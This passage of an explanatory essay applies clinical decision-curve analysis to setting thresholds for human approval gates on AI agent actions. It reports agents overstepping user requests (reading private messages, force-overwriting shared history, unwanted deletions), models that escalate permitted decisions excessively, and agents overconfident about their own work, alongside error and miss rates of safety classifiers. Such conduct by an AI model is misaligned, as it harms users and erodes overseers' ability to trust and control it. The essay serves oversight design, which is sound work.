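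The clot study also compared stated thresholds with practice. When asked directly what risk of a clot they considered high, the physicians gave a median answer of 5%. A cost-effectiveness model put the threshold for treatment at 1.0%. In the records of 47,889 patients at the same group of hospitals, the chance of getting the drug reached 50% at a predicted risk of 1.25%. That figure is a rough summary of practice at best, because only 26% of patients had a risk at least that high, yet 61% received the drug. Fewer than 4% of patients would have qualified at the physicians' stated threshold of 5%.

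Jacobs and colleagues tested practice with vignettes, short descriptions of patients for whom the students had to choose whether to act.

| Decision | Stated threshold | Calculated from outcomes | From decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent clots (Mittman and colleagues) | 5% | 1.0% | 1.25% (records) |
| Treat tuberculosis, South Asia (Sreeramareddy and colleagues) | 25% | 5.9% | |
| Treat tuberculosis, Rwanda (de Rooij and colleagues) | 52.5% | 2.7% | |
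| Treat drug-resistant tuberculosis (Jacobs and colleagues) | 50–53% | | 36% (vignettes) |
| Isolate for COVID-19 (Jacobs and colleagues) | 43% | | 24% (vignettes) |

In every row, the stated threshold is the highest. People require more certainty when they answer in the abstract than when a patient is in front of them, and more than the calculation justifies. If the same happened at a gate, stated harm ratios would be too low and too many harmful actions would get through. But the effect may not carry over to gates, because a needless prompt does not injure anyone, and Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the principle of doing no harm weighs more heavily in group discussion.

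In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether decisions follow a threshold at all. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practicing physicians, six vignettes about a clot in the lung or a relapse of leukemia, and varied the treatment's benefit relative to its harm. The chance of a lung clot was always 50%. All 41 would have given the treatment when it had a clear advantage, and 16 would have when the advantage was smallest. Decisions therefore moved in the direction the threshold model predicts.

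The researchers told participants the formula's threshold before the first case of each disease. The formula favored treatment in all six cases, but participants followed it in 168 of 246 decisions (68%). Thresholds from each participant's own regret ratings matched 76% of decisions, and a model that combined the formula with the regret ratings matched 85%. The sample is small, and participants may have made their choices consistent with their regret ratings because they gave both in one sitting. Still, the regret scales appear to measure something that affects physicians' decisions.

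For the same lung-clot patient, people gave benefit-to-harm ratios from 0.75 to 49.5, which correspond to thresholds from 57% down to 2%. These differences can persist. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite their earlier work with 165 general practitioners, in which those who readily referred patients for one type of cancer also did so for another about a year later. A team that asks only one person may therefore be measuring that person's temperament. If it asks several people, it should record each answer separately, because combining different answers is a separate decision.

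### Rules that users write in advance

Permission settings don't require numbers, because the user marks types of action as "allow", "ask" or "never". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it.

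One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
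| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Compared with approving every action, the rules cut prompts by about 40%, but people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap with the model's group was 14.5 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

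Participants mostly deferred the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when prompted. Broad categories partly explain why people chose "ask". For example, "never delete anything" would have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate file that the user wanted gone. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for actions involving private information, all of which were unrequested.

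Everything in the experiment was simulated, and Yan added 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment. The result was similar without them. The experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why people with rules approved more.

An "ask" rule is a poor basis for a threshold because it contains no trade-off. It applies equally to a deletion with a 0.1% risk and one with a 30% risk. A harm ratio combined with a risk score could separate the two without requiring the user to foresee every case.

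### Why past approvals are poor evidence

A team can't work out the harm ratio from logs of what people approved, even with months of data, so it still has to ask them. By the time reviewers see a prompt, the interruption has already happened, and they decide only whether the action should go ahead. Their approval doesn't show whether being asked was worth the trouble.

Suppose a careful reviewer approves the 93 of 100 prompts whose actions are harmless and rejects the other 7. The gate has produced about 13 false alarms per catch. That is worthwhile if a catch is worth 199 false alarms but not if it is worth 3, and the log doesn't show which is true. Real logs are even less informative, because tired people approve things they have not read.

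The log also includes only actions that reached a person, and the rules in force at the time influenced the decisions it records. Mittman and colleagues mention decades of hospital quality targets that favored clot prevention, so prescribing records partly reflect what hospitals rewarded. Jacobs and colleagues warn that decisions about vignettes may reproduce existing guidelines unless researchers tell people to answer as if there were none. Company policy or the placement of the "approve" button could similarly influence decisions at a gate.

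People also depart from what they said they wanted. Before Yan's simulated day, participants answered questions about the kinds of action they would later face. Those who had answered "never" still approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that "ask" rules sent back to them. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details or given in to a polite request, and we can't tell which from the approvals alone.

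### A protocol for one class of action

The following procedure adapts the clinical methods to a gate. Its numbers are made up and continue the branch example, in which a review costs $2 and prevents 80% of the loss.

1. **Name the class narrowly.** "Deleting things" is too broad, as Yan's categories were. "Deleting branches on the shared server that the user did not list by name" is about right. If some deletions in a class would cost ten times as much as others and the gate can tell them apart, split the class.

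2. **Describe a miss.** Say who notices, how long the repair takes and what nobody can recover. Use several cases, because the most common one can mislead. Suppose that of ten unwanted deletions, eight cost $60 each to put right, one costs $520 and one costs $4,000. The usual loss is $60, but the average is $500. The first figure gives a harm ratio of 23 and a threshold of 4.2%, and the second gives 199 and 0.5%. Describing several cases with their frequencies also keeps the one dramatic story from taking over.

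3. **Describe an interruption.** "You get a message, read a command and a list of branches, and answer. It takes two minutes, and the agent waits." Include the time it takes to get back to other work, if that matters.

4. **Ask for the largest acceptable number.** "To catch one deletion like these, how many harmless ones would you be willing to check?" Begin with numbers that are plainly acceptable and plainly absurd, and narrow the gap from both ends. Start from different numbers with different people, so that one starting point does not pull every answer toward it. Put no upper limit on the scale. Write down the highest number that is clearly worth it and the lowest that is clearly too many. If these are 50 and 300, the thresholds are 1/51 and 1/301, or 2% and 0.33%. If the person says that no number is too many, write that down and do not press for a figure, since some losses are too large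 to price this way.

5. **Compare the answer with incident costs.** Take the average loss from past incidents, multiply it by the share that review averts, subtract the cost of a review and divide by that cost. Here that is (400 − 2)/2, or 199, which lies inside the range. If the stated range had been 5 to 10, show the person both results and ask what accounts for the difference. The tuberculosis studies suggest that people often combine the parts badly even when they know them. But the person may also be counting something that the accounts leave out, such as a customer's trust, and then the accounts need correcting.

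6. **Try the answer on old prompts.** Draw 100 past prompts from the class and have someone who did not handle them judge which actions were harmful, without seeing the original decisions. If two were harmful, asking about everything costs 49 needless reviews per catch. A person whose range starts at 50 should be content to go on checking every one. If that prospect appalls them, either the number was too high or the interruption costs more than step 3 allowed. For rarer harms, 100 prompts will often contain none, and this check will need a much larger sample.

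7. **Show the person the resulting threshold and let them revise it.** Keep both answers, along with the descriptions from steps 2 and 3. Ask again when the facts behind them change. If the company starts backing up the server every night, for example, a lost branch may cost ten minutes instead of a day, and the old harm ratio will be far too high.

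## Computing net benefit for a gate

A harm ratio, or a range such as the 50 to 300 in the branch example, doesn't show whether a particular gate is worth having. That also depends on how many harmful actions the gate catches and how many harmless ones it stops. Net benefit combines the two in one number:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold probability. The factor t / (1 − t) is the odds of the threshold, which equals 1 divided by the harm ratio. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one catch. An equivalent formula uses rates instead of counts:

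net benefit = base rate × sensitivity − (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × t / (1 − t)

### A test for prostate cancer

In the hypothetical group of men described by Vickers and colleagues, 10% have high-grade prostate cancer. Besides the prediction model, their example includes a simple yes/no test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 men, 100 have the cancer. The test finds 40 of them and sends 90 other men for unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, the three options compare as follows:

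- Biopsy after a positive test: 40/1,000 − 90/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03
- Biopsy for every man: 100/1,000 − 900/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0
- Biopsy for no one: 0

For a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, a test that misses 60% of cancers is still better than either default policy, biopsying every man or biopsying none. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of exactly zero because one man in ten has cancer, which matches the doctor's limit. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) show in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* that the two default policies always have the same net benefit when the threshold equals the base rate.

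Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding three cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer has to convert the costs to dollars before subtracting them, and the threshold similarly sets the rate for converting false positives into units of true positives.

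Net benefit can't exceed the base rate, which is the net benefit of a perfect test, one that finds every case and raises no false alarms. Kerr and colleagues suggest dividing net benefit by the base rate to get a percentage of the maximum. For the prostate test this is 0.03/0.1, or 30%. The percentage is easier to read at a gate, where harmful actions are rare and the raw numbers are tiny.

A full decision analysis, which scores every outcome separately, gives the same answer as net benefit if the threshold matches the scores. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) scores a healthy man without a biopsy at 1, an unnecessary biopsy at 0.95, a detected cancer at 0.8 and a missed one at 0.35. Detecting a cancer therefore raises the score by 0.45 and an unnecessary biopsy lowers it by 0.05, which gives a harm ratio of 9 and a threshold of 10%. In a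 real data set, the average score was 0.9161 with a biopsy for every man and 0.8529 with a biopsy for none. The difference divided by 0.45 is 0.14, which is also the net benefit of biopsy for every man at a 10% threshold.

### Reviews avoided and the cost of checking

When the usual practice is to intervene in every case, Vickers and colleagues recommend counting the interventions that a test avoids. Compared with biopsy for every man, the prostate test spares 810 of 900 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses 60 cancers. At a harm ratio of 9, those 60 misses are as bad as 540 unnecessary biopsies. Using the test is therefore equivalent to avoiding 270 (810 − 540) unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 men, or 27 per 100, without missing any cancers.

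For a team that now approves every action by hand, the same calculation gives reviews avoided:

reviews avoided per action = (net benefit of the gate − net benefit of asking about everything) × harm ratio

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes net benefit for the treated from net benefit for the untreated, and reviews avoided is a measure of the latter. At any one threshold, both measures rank gates in the same order, but the differences between gates look much larger in reviews avoided than in catches because the formula multiplies them by the harm ratio. A claim that a gate "avoids 96 reviews per 100 actions" is therefore hard to judge without knowing the harm ratio.

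Neither measure includes the harm of running the test. Vickers and colleagues account for it by asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. The test harm is one divided by that number, and they subtract it from net benefit. If the answer is 100 men, the test harm is 0.01 and the net benefit of the prostate test falls from 0.03 to 0.02.

At a gate, test harm covers computing costs and delay. Suppose each classifier call costs one cent. In the branch example, a review costs $2 and averts $400 of loss, so a catch is worth $398. The test harm is $0.01/$398, or about 25 catches per million actions, which is the rate at which a perfect classifier would break even. For the $10 refund, a catch is worth only $6, and the test harm is about 1,670 catches per million actions. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong, there are only 1,000 errors per million to catch, so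 even a perfect classifier would cost more than it saved.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic published error rates for both stages of its auto mode classifier in March 2026. The false positive rates come from 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The miss rates are rough because they come from 52 real actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | False positive rate | Miss rate | Sensitivity |
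|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| Full pipeline (fast filter, then reasoning) | 0.4% | 17% | 83% |

Because the second stage sees only actions that the fast filter has flagged, it can clear those actions but can't flag new ones. It clears most of the false alarms, but also some of the real dangers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared history.

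To compare the two versions with the default policies, we assume that every flag goes to a person, although auto mode normally returns a flagged action to the agent as a refusal. We also assume that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that reviewers stop every harmful action they see, though real reviewers let some through. A million actions then include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones.

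| Policy | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 |
| Full pipeline | 830 | 3,996 |
| Fast filter alone | 934 | 84,915 |
| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 999,000 |

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes how to turn such counts into a curve. The analyst picks a threshold, flags every case whose predicted risk reaches it, counts the true and false positives, and computes net benefit, then repeats this for other thresholds and for the policy of treating everyone. The analyst codes the results of a yes/no test as probabilities of 1 and 0, so the test flags the same cases at every threshold. For Anthropic's classifier, only the weight on false positives changes along the curve.

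The next table gives net benefit in catches per million actions. The harm ratio is 3 for the refund, 199 for the branches and 39,999 for the customer database.

| Harm ratio | Threshold | Allow everything | Full pipeline | Fast filter alone | Ask about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | **0** | −502 | −27,371 | −332,000 |
| 199 | 0.5% | 0 | **810** | 507 | −4,020 |
| 1,999 | 0.05% | 0 | 828 | **892** | 500 |
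| 39,999 | 0.0025% | 0 | 830 | 932 | **975** |

Each of the four policies is best in one of the rows. At a harm ratio of 199, the full pipeline achieves 81% of the maximum. Compared with asking about everything, it spares people 995,004 needless reviews but misses 170 harmful actions, which are as bad as 33,830 needless reviews. The difference is about 961,000 reviews per million actions, or 96 per 100 actions.

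### Where the best policy changes

The exact switching points follow from setting two net benefits equal. Write π for the base rate, S for sensitivity, F for the false positive rate and R for the harm ratio. A policy's net benefit is

π × S − (1 − π) × F / R

Policy 2 catches more than policy 1 and also raises more false alarms. They are equally good when

π × (S₂ − S₁) = (1 − π) × (F₂ − F₁) / R

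which gives

R = (1 − π) / π × (F₂ − F₁) / (S₂ − S₁)

This is the number of extra false alarms for each extra catch. Moving from allowing everything to using the full pipeline adds 3,996 false alarms and 830 catches, or 4.8 false alarms per catch.

| Move | Extra false alarms | Extra catches | Worthwhile above a harm ratio of | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything → full pipeline | 3,996 | 830 | 4.8 | 17% |
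| Full pipeline → fast filter alone | 80,919 | 104 | 778 | 0.13% |
| Fast filter alone → ask about everything | 914,085 | 66 | 13,850 | 0.0072% |

A decision curve usually has an evenly spaced threshold axis. If that axis ran from 0 to 20%, two of these three points would fall in the first hundredth of the plot's width. A logarithmic axis of harm ratios is easier to read.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows how to check such results without computing net benefit. A model is better than treating no one when the share of flagged patients who have the disease is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone when the share of unflagged patients who have it is below the threshold. Of the actions the full pipeline flags, 830 of 4,826 (17%) are harmful. Of those the fast filter lets through, 66 of 914,151 (0.0072%) are harmful. These percentages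 match the first and last thresholds in the table. The middle threshold, 0.13%, is the share of harmful actions among those the second stage releases. A team should drop the second stage if it would want a person to review actions with that much risk.

The upper switching points are unstable because they depend on small differences between miss rates. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company. The fast filter missed 1.8% of them and the full pipeline missed 5.7%. With these miss rates and the same false positive rates, the first switching point falls slightly, from 4.8 to 4.2, but the second rises from 778 to about 2,070 and the third from 13,850 to about 50,800.

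Some gates are never the best option, whatever the harm ratio. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode blocked 27 of 142 harmful actions (19.0%) and 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). A gate that stops harmless actions slightly more often than harmful ones is worse than stopping actions at random, so one of the two default policies would be better at any harm ratio and base rate. This is a secondhand account of a test designed to be hard, so it is weak evidence about auto mode in ordinary use. It is still a reason to measure a gate on the kind of action it will face.

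Anthropic has changed the classifier since March. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study, or 89%. On synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. The announcement omits the matching false positive rates, which are needed to compute a new curve. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. For many users, asking about everything is therefore no longer the usual practice, so "reviews avoided" is a less natural description of the gate's value.

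### What changes with the base rate

The choice of gate depends on the base rate, although the threshold does not. In the formula for R, (1 − π) / π is the odds that an action is harmless, and every switching point rises in proportion to these odds.

| Base rate | Full pipeline beats allowing everything above | Fast filter alone beats the pipeline above | Asking about everything beats the filter above |
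|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.48 | 77 | 1,370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 778 | 13,850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 7,790 | 138,600 |

For the branch deletions, which have a harm ratio of 199, the team should use the fast filter alone and accept the extra prompts if one in 100 deletions is unwanted. If one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is unwanted, it should use the full pipeline. If the agent improves until fewer than about one in 41,000 is unwanted, the team should allow them all.

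The table of net benefits uses the same curve for refunds, branches and databases. This is a simplification, because the three probably have different base rates and a classifier may detect some kinds of error more easily than others. Kerr and colleagues show how misleading a shared curve can be with two made-up risk models whose curves are nearly identical for a whole population. The population contains two groups, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. From the overall curve, the second model appears to have a net benefit of 0.196 in the first group and 0.134 in the second, but the true values are 0.143 and 0.191. Each model is better for a different group, which can't be seen from the overall curve. A team should draw a separate curve for each class of action that has its own harm ratio.

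The calculation also simplifies by treating every false alarm as equally harmful, when the harm depends partly on how many others occur. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, which raises the harm ratio and favors the fast filter alone. But a person has to step in once a session reaches 20 refusals. At an 8.5% false positive rate, harmless actions alone would bring a session to that limit after about 235 classifier calls, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

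### Why a curve can't choose the threshold

A team has to choose its thresholds before it looks at the curve. Vickers and colleagues call using the curve to choose them a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding", and Kerr and colleagues describe two forms of this mistake.

Net benefits at different thresholds aren't comparable, because each threshold weighs false alarms against catches differently. Some people still choose the threshold with the highest net benefit. This favors low thresholds, since net benefit normally falls as the threshold rises and false alarms weigh more. In the gate example, the highest value is 1,000 catches per million, which asking about everything approaches as the threshold nears zero. The score improves only because the formula gives people's time almost no weight.

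Other people look for the threshold at which the gate's lead over the default policies is largest. Kerr and colleagues say this tends to produce high thresholds. For a yes/no classifier, the lead is always largest when the threshold equals the base rate, because the two defaults have equal net benefit there. The lead at that point is the base rate multiplied by the Youden index, so this method repeats the error of choosing a cut-off by that index.

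When one action in 1,000 is harmful, a gate's largest lead over the better of escalating everything and escalating nothing comes at a harm ratio of 999. A team that used this ratio for branch deletions would choose the fast filter alone, which has a net benefit of 849 catches per million actions, compared with 826 for the full pipeline. But the team's actual harm ratio for branch deletions is 199, at which the filter's net benefit is 507 and the pipeline's is 810. By choosing the filter, the team would lose the equivalent of 303 catches per million actions, mostly through unnecessary interruptions.

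*Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) gives an example in which a model for cancer biopsy has a clear advantage at thresholds from 25% to 50%. However, doctors typically do a biopsy at a risk of around 10%, and at that threshold the model is worse than biopsying every man. Doctors therefore should not use it, and recommending it for the 25% to 50% range would be careless.

Kerr and colleagues give a simple proof that the right trade-off between harms and benefits cannot be calculated from the data used to draw a decision curve. Those data can consist of only predicted risks and actual outcomes, which don't include how much a biopsy hurts or how much an early diagnosis helps. Logs of agent actions also lack information about how harmful or beneficial each outcome is.

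Using the wrong threshold can also reverse a comparison between policies. In the full decision analysis of prostate biopsy, the scores implied a threshold of 10%, and biopsy for every man was better than following one of the prediction models with a cut-off of 25%. The decision curve at 25% shows the opposite, because an unnecessary biopsy counts three times as much at that threshold as at 10%.

### What a curve can decide

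A curve can show that a disagreement about the harm ratio doesn't affect which policy is best. With a base rate of one in 1,000, the full pipeline is the best of the four policies at harm ratios from 4.8 to 778. This covers the whole range of 50 to 300 in the branch example, so nobody needs to narrow that range. If the range had been 500 to 2,000, the choice between the pipeline and the fast filter would depend on where in the range the true ratio fell. The team would then have to ask more questions or accept that neither gate is clearly better. Kerr and colleagues point out that no curve is needed when everyone already agrees on a single threshold, since one net benefit calculation for each option is enough.

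A decision curve can also help choose between versions of a classifier. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's tool calls, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic rejected it. Anthropic also tried rewording the prompt to fix the consent errors, but says the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Both judgments depend on how many false alarms are acceptable for each harmful action caught, so other people could check them if Anthropic stated its harm ratio and each version's error rates.

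Changing a classifier's cut-off is legitimate as long as the harm ratio stays fixed. If a score is poorly calibrated, then at a harm ratio of 199, flagging actions at a score of 3% may give a higher net benefit than flagging them at 0.5%. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) proposes plotting the highest net benefit that any cut-off could achieve at each harm ratio. The gap between this line and the model's curve shows how much a team could gain just by correcting the probabilities.

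Gates should be compared on the same test actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved actions that went outside the agent's restricted environment, which suggests a false positive rate of about 0.9%. It stopped 90.3% of synthetic actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. If we use the 83% catch rate of Anthropic's pipeline in real sessions, OpenAI's reviewer would be the better choice above a harm ratio of about 68. If we use the pipeline's 94.3% catch rate in the synthetic data-leak test, OpenAI's reviewer would be worse at every harm ratio, because it would have more misses and more false alarms. The ranking depends on the test set, so these figures can't show which product is better.

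### Cost curves and the Brier score

Computer scientists have their own version of the decision curve. A cost curve plots the expected loss from errors, so lower is better, against the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Millard and colleagues show that one type, the Brier curve, has the same horizontal axis as a decision curve and contains the same information. At a threshold t, its height is

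loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × base rate × miss rate + t × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

and the two measures are related by

net benefit = base rate − loss / (2 × (1 − t))

For the prostate test at a 10% threshold, the loss is 2 × (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.126. The net benefit is then 0.1 − 0.126/1.8, or 0.03, as before. At any one threshold, the same model is therefore best on both curves.

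Decision curves and Brier curves differ when someone averages over thresholds. A decision curve fixes the value of a catch at 1 and lets the loss from a false alarm vary. A Brier curve fixes the sum of the losses from a miss and a false alarm at 2, so one falls as the other rises. Millard and colleagues warn that neither assumption holds in general, and that anyone who combines thresholds should work out the losses for the case at hand.

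The average height of the Brier curve is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. It is a standard measure of forecasts, but it weights every threshold from 0 to 100% equally. Half the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a needless prompt is worse than letting a harmful action through, and only 0.5% falls on harm ratios above 199. For a classifier that answers only yes or no, the Brier score is the share of wrong decisions. In the example with one harmful action in 1,000, that is 0.42% for Anthropic's full pipeline and 0.1% for allowing everything, so having no gate would score better.

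Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* by using a Brier score that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds. They tested it on models that predict breast cancer, for which recommended treatment thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, adjusted during training for a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for the others) but the best score within the recommended range (0.000545, compared with 0.000662).

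They also define a bounded version of log loss, another standard measure of forecasts. It spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the harm ratio, so ratios from 10 to 100 count as much as ratios from 100 to 1,000. This version better suits a gate whose plausible harm ratios span several powers of ten, provided the team chooses the range before seeing the scores.

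## Estimating the probability that an action is harmful

A threshold of 1% is useful only if about one in a hundred of the actions scored at 1% turns out to be harmful. The cancer model still ranked every patient correctly after someone divided its outputs by ten. To see the effect of the same mistake at a gate, suppose 10,000 actions reach a gate with a threshold of 1%, so catching one harmful action is worth 99 false alarms. Of these, 9,000 have a 0.1% risk of being harmful, 900 have a 2% risk and 100 have a 20% risk. On average, 47 of the 10,000 are harmful.

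| Scores | Reviews | Harmful actions caught | Misses | Net benefit, in catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 38 | 9 | 28.3 |
| Divided by ten | 100 | 20 | 27 | 19.2 |
| Multiplied by ten, up to 100% | 10,000 | 47 | 0 | −53.5 |

The order of the actions is the same in every row. Dividing the scores by ten triples the misses because it has the same effect as raising the threshold to 10%. A team that chose a harm ratio of 99 would then have a gate set for a ratio of 9. Multiplying the scores by ten sends everything to review, which at this harm ratio is worse than having no gate.

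*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 2 million British patients that compared two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The models had nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the disease than to a random patient who doesn't. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk, so at the usual 20% threshold it would select 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Underestimating risk matters too. Vickers and colleagues mention a prostate cancer model that, for this reason, was worse than giving every man a biopsy.

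DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that adding a constant bias to an agent's confidence raises its expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more. The bias matters more when the threshold for acting is high. If an agent that should act at 75% confidence is overconfident by 2 percentage points, it acts when the true probability that the action is safe is only 73%, which makes little difference. With a 99% threshold, the same bias means it acts at 97% and accepts a 3% risk of harm instead of the intended 1%.

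### Wrong answers, failed tasks and harmful actions

A gate needs the probability that the responsible people would not want this action carried out. Agents usually report something else, such as the chance that an answer is right or that the task will succeed. In the branch example, the agent may be 99% sure that its pattern matches the old branches and 95% sure that it can finish tidying up. Both figures may be correct, but neither accounts for the possibility that the user meant only the local copies. An agent can also fail at its task without harming anyone, as when a coding agent's patch fails its tests.

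*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues that the correctness of a single step is poorly defined in a long task because many routes can lead to the goal. It therefore trains an agent's confidence to predict whether the whole attempt will succeed. This prediction helps decide whether to let the agent continue, but it is the wrong quantity for an approval gate because a successful attempt can include an unwanted deletion.

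In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report both its confidence that the action brings the task closer to completion and its uncertainty about whether the user has fully specified the goal. The agent asks a question if its uncertainty about the goal is high enough. Matsnev made half the tasks in a simulated household deliberately vague and tested five models. He scored them by F1, which combines the share of vague tasks that the agent questioned with the share of its questions that were warranted. The average F1 was 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence. For the branch deletion, uncertainty about the goal is more relevant than confidence in the action, but it isn't a probability of harm, because an agent can be very uncertain about a vague request for a shirt and still do little damage by misreading it.

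Some systems estimate harm more directly. *CORA* (2026) scores the risk that each action an agent proposes on a phone is harmful. *NEXUS* (2026) estimates the probability that a whole plan is unsafe from features such as the number of irreversible steps. Zhang and colleagues multiply the probability of failure by its consequence, which gives the expected loss only if "failure" includes steps that run as planned but that nobody wanted.

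### The thresholds that models already have

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether eight language models escalate at sensible levels of confidence. They used records of human decisions and had the models predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would rate a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

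The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases, to separate the model's caution from its opinion of its own accuracy. For example, they might tell it that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this figure, fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates, and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call the implicit threshold. The last column below shows this threshold converted into a cost using their formula.

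| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite cost |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicts the threshold. A team that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would cut the implied weight given to an error to a fifth of its previous value without anyone deciding to. The thresholds are rough estimates because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

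The researchers then left out the accuracy figure and inferred how accurate each model believed itself to be from the stated accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The models' average inferred self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. Because these beliefs were inferred, a model that was merely more willing to act without the figure would also look overconfident.

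Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. A gate that handles refunds and deletions could have the same problem, so a team should check calibration separately for each type of action.

Telling a model how much worse an error is than a review helped only some of the time. The next table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating when an error was four times as bad as a review, so the correct threshold for acting was a 75% chance of being right.

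| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to get the error rate from the accuracy in the prompt, multiply it by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including those on the film task, which was not in its training data.

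But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the fine-tuned model was right only about 84% of the time. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85% and generally too high, and then did the arithmetic correctly. This error rarely changes the decision when the cost ratio is extreme, but at a ratio of 4 the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply a threshold but not to estimate the probability, which nobody supplies at a real gate.

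### Agents' forecasts of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 the same 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each proposed patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. The researchers grouped these estimates by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the actual success rate in each group, a measure called expected calibration error. An error of 0.30 means an average gap of 30 percentage points.

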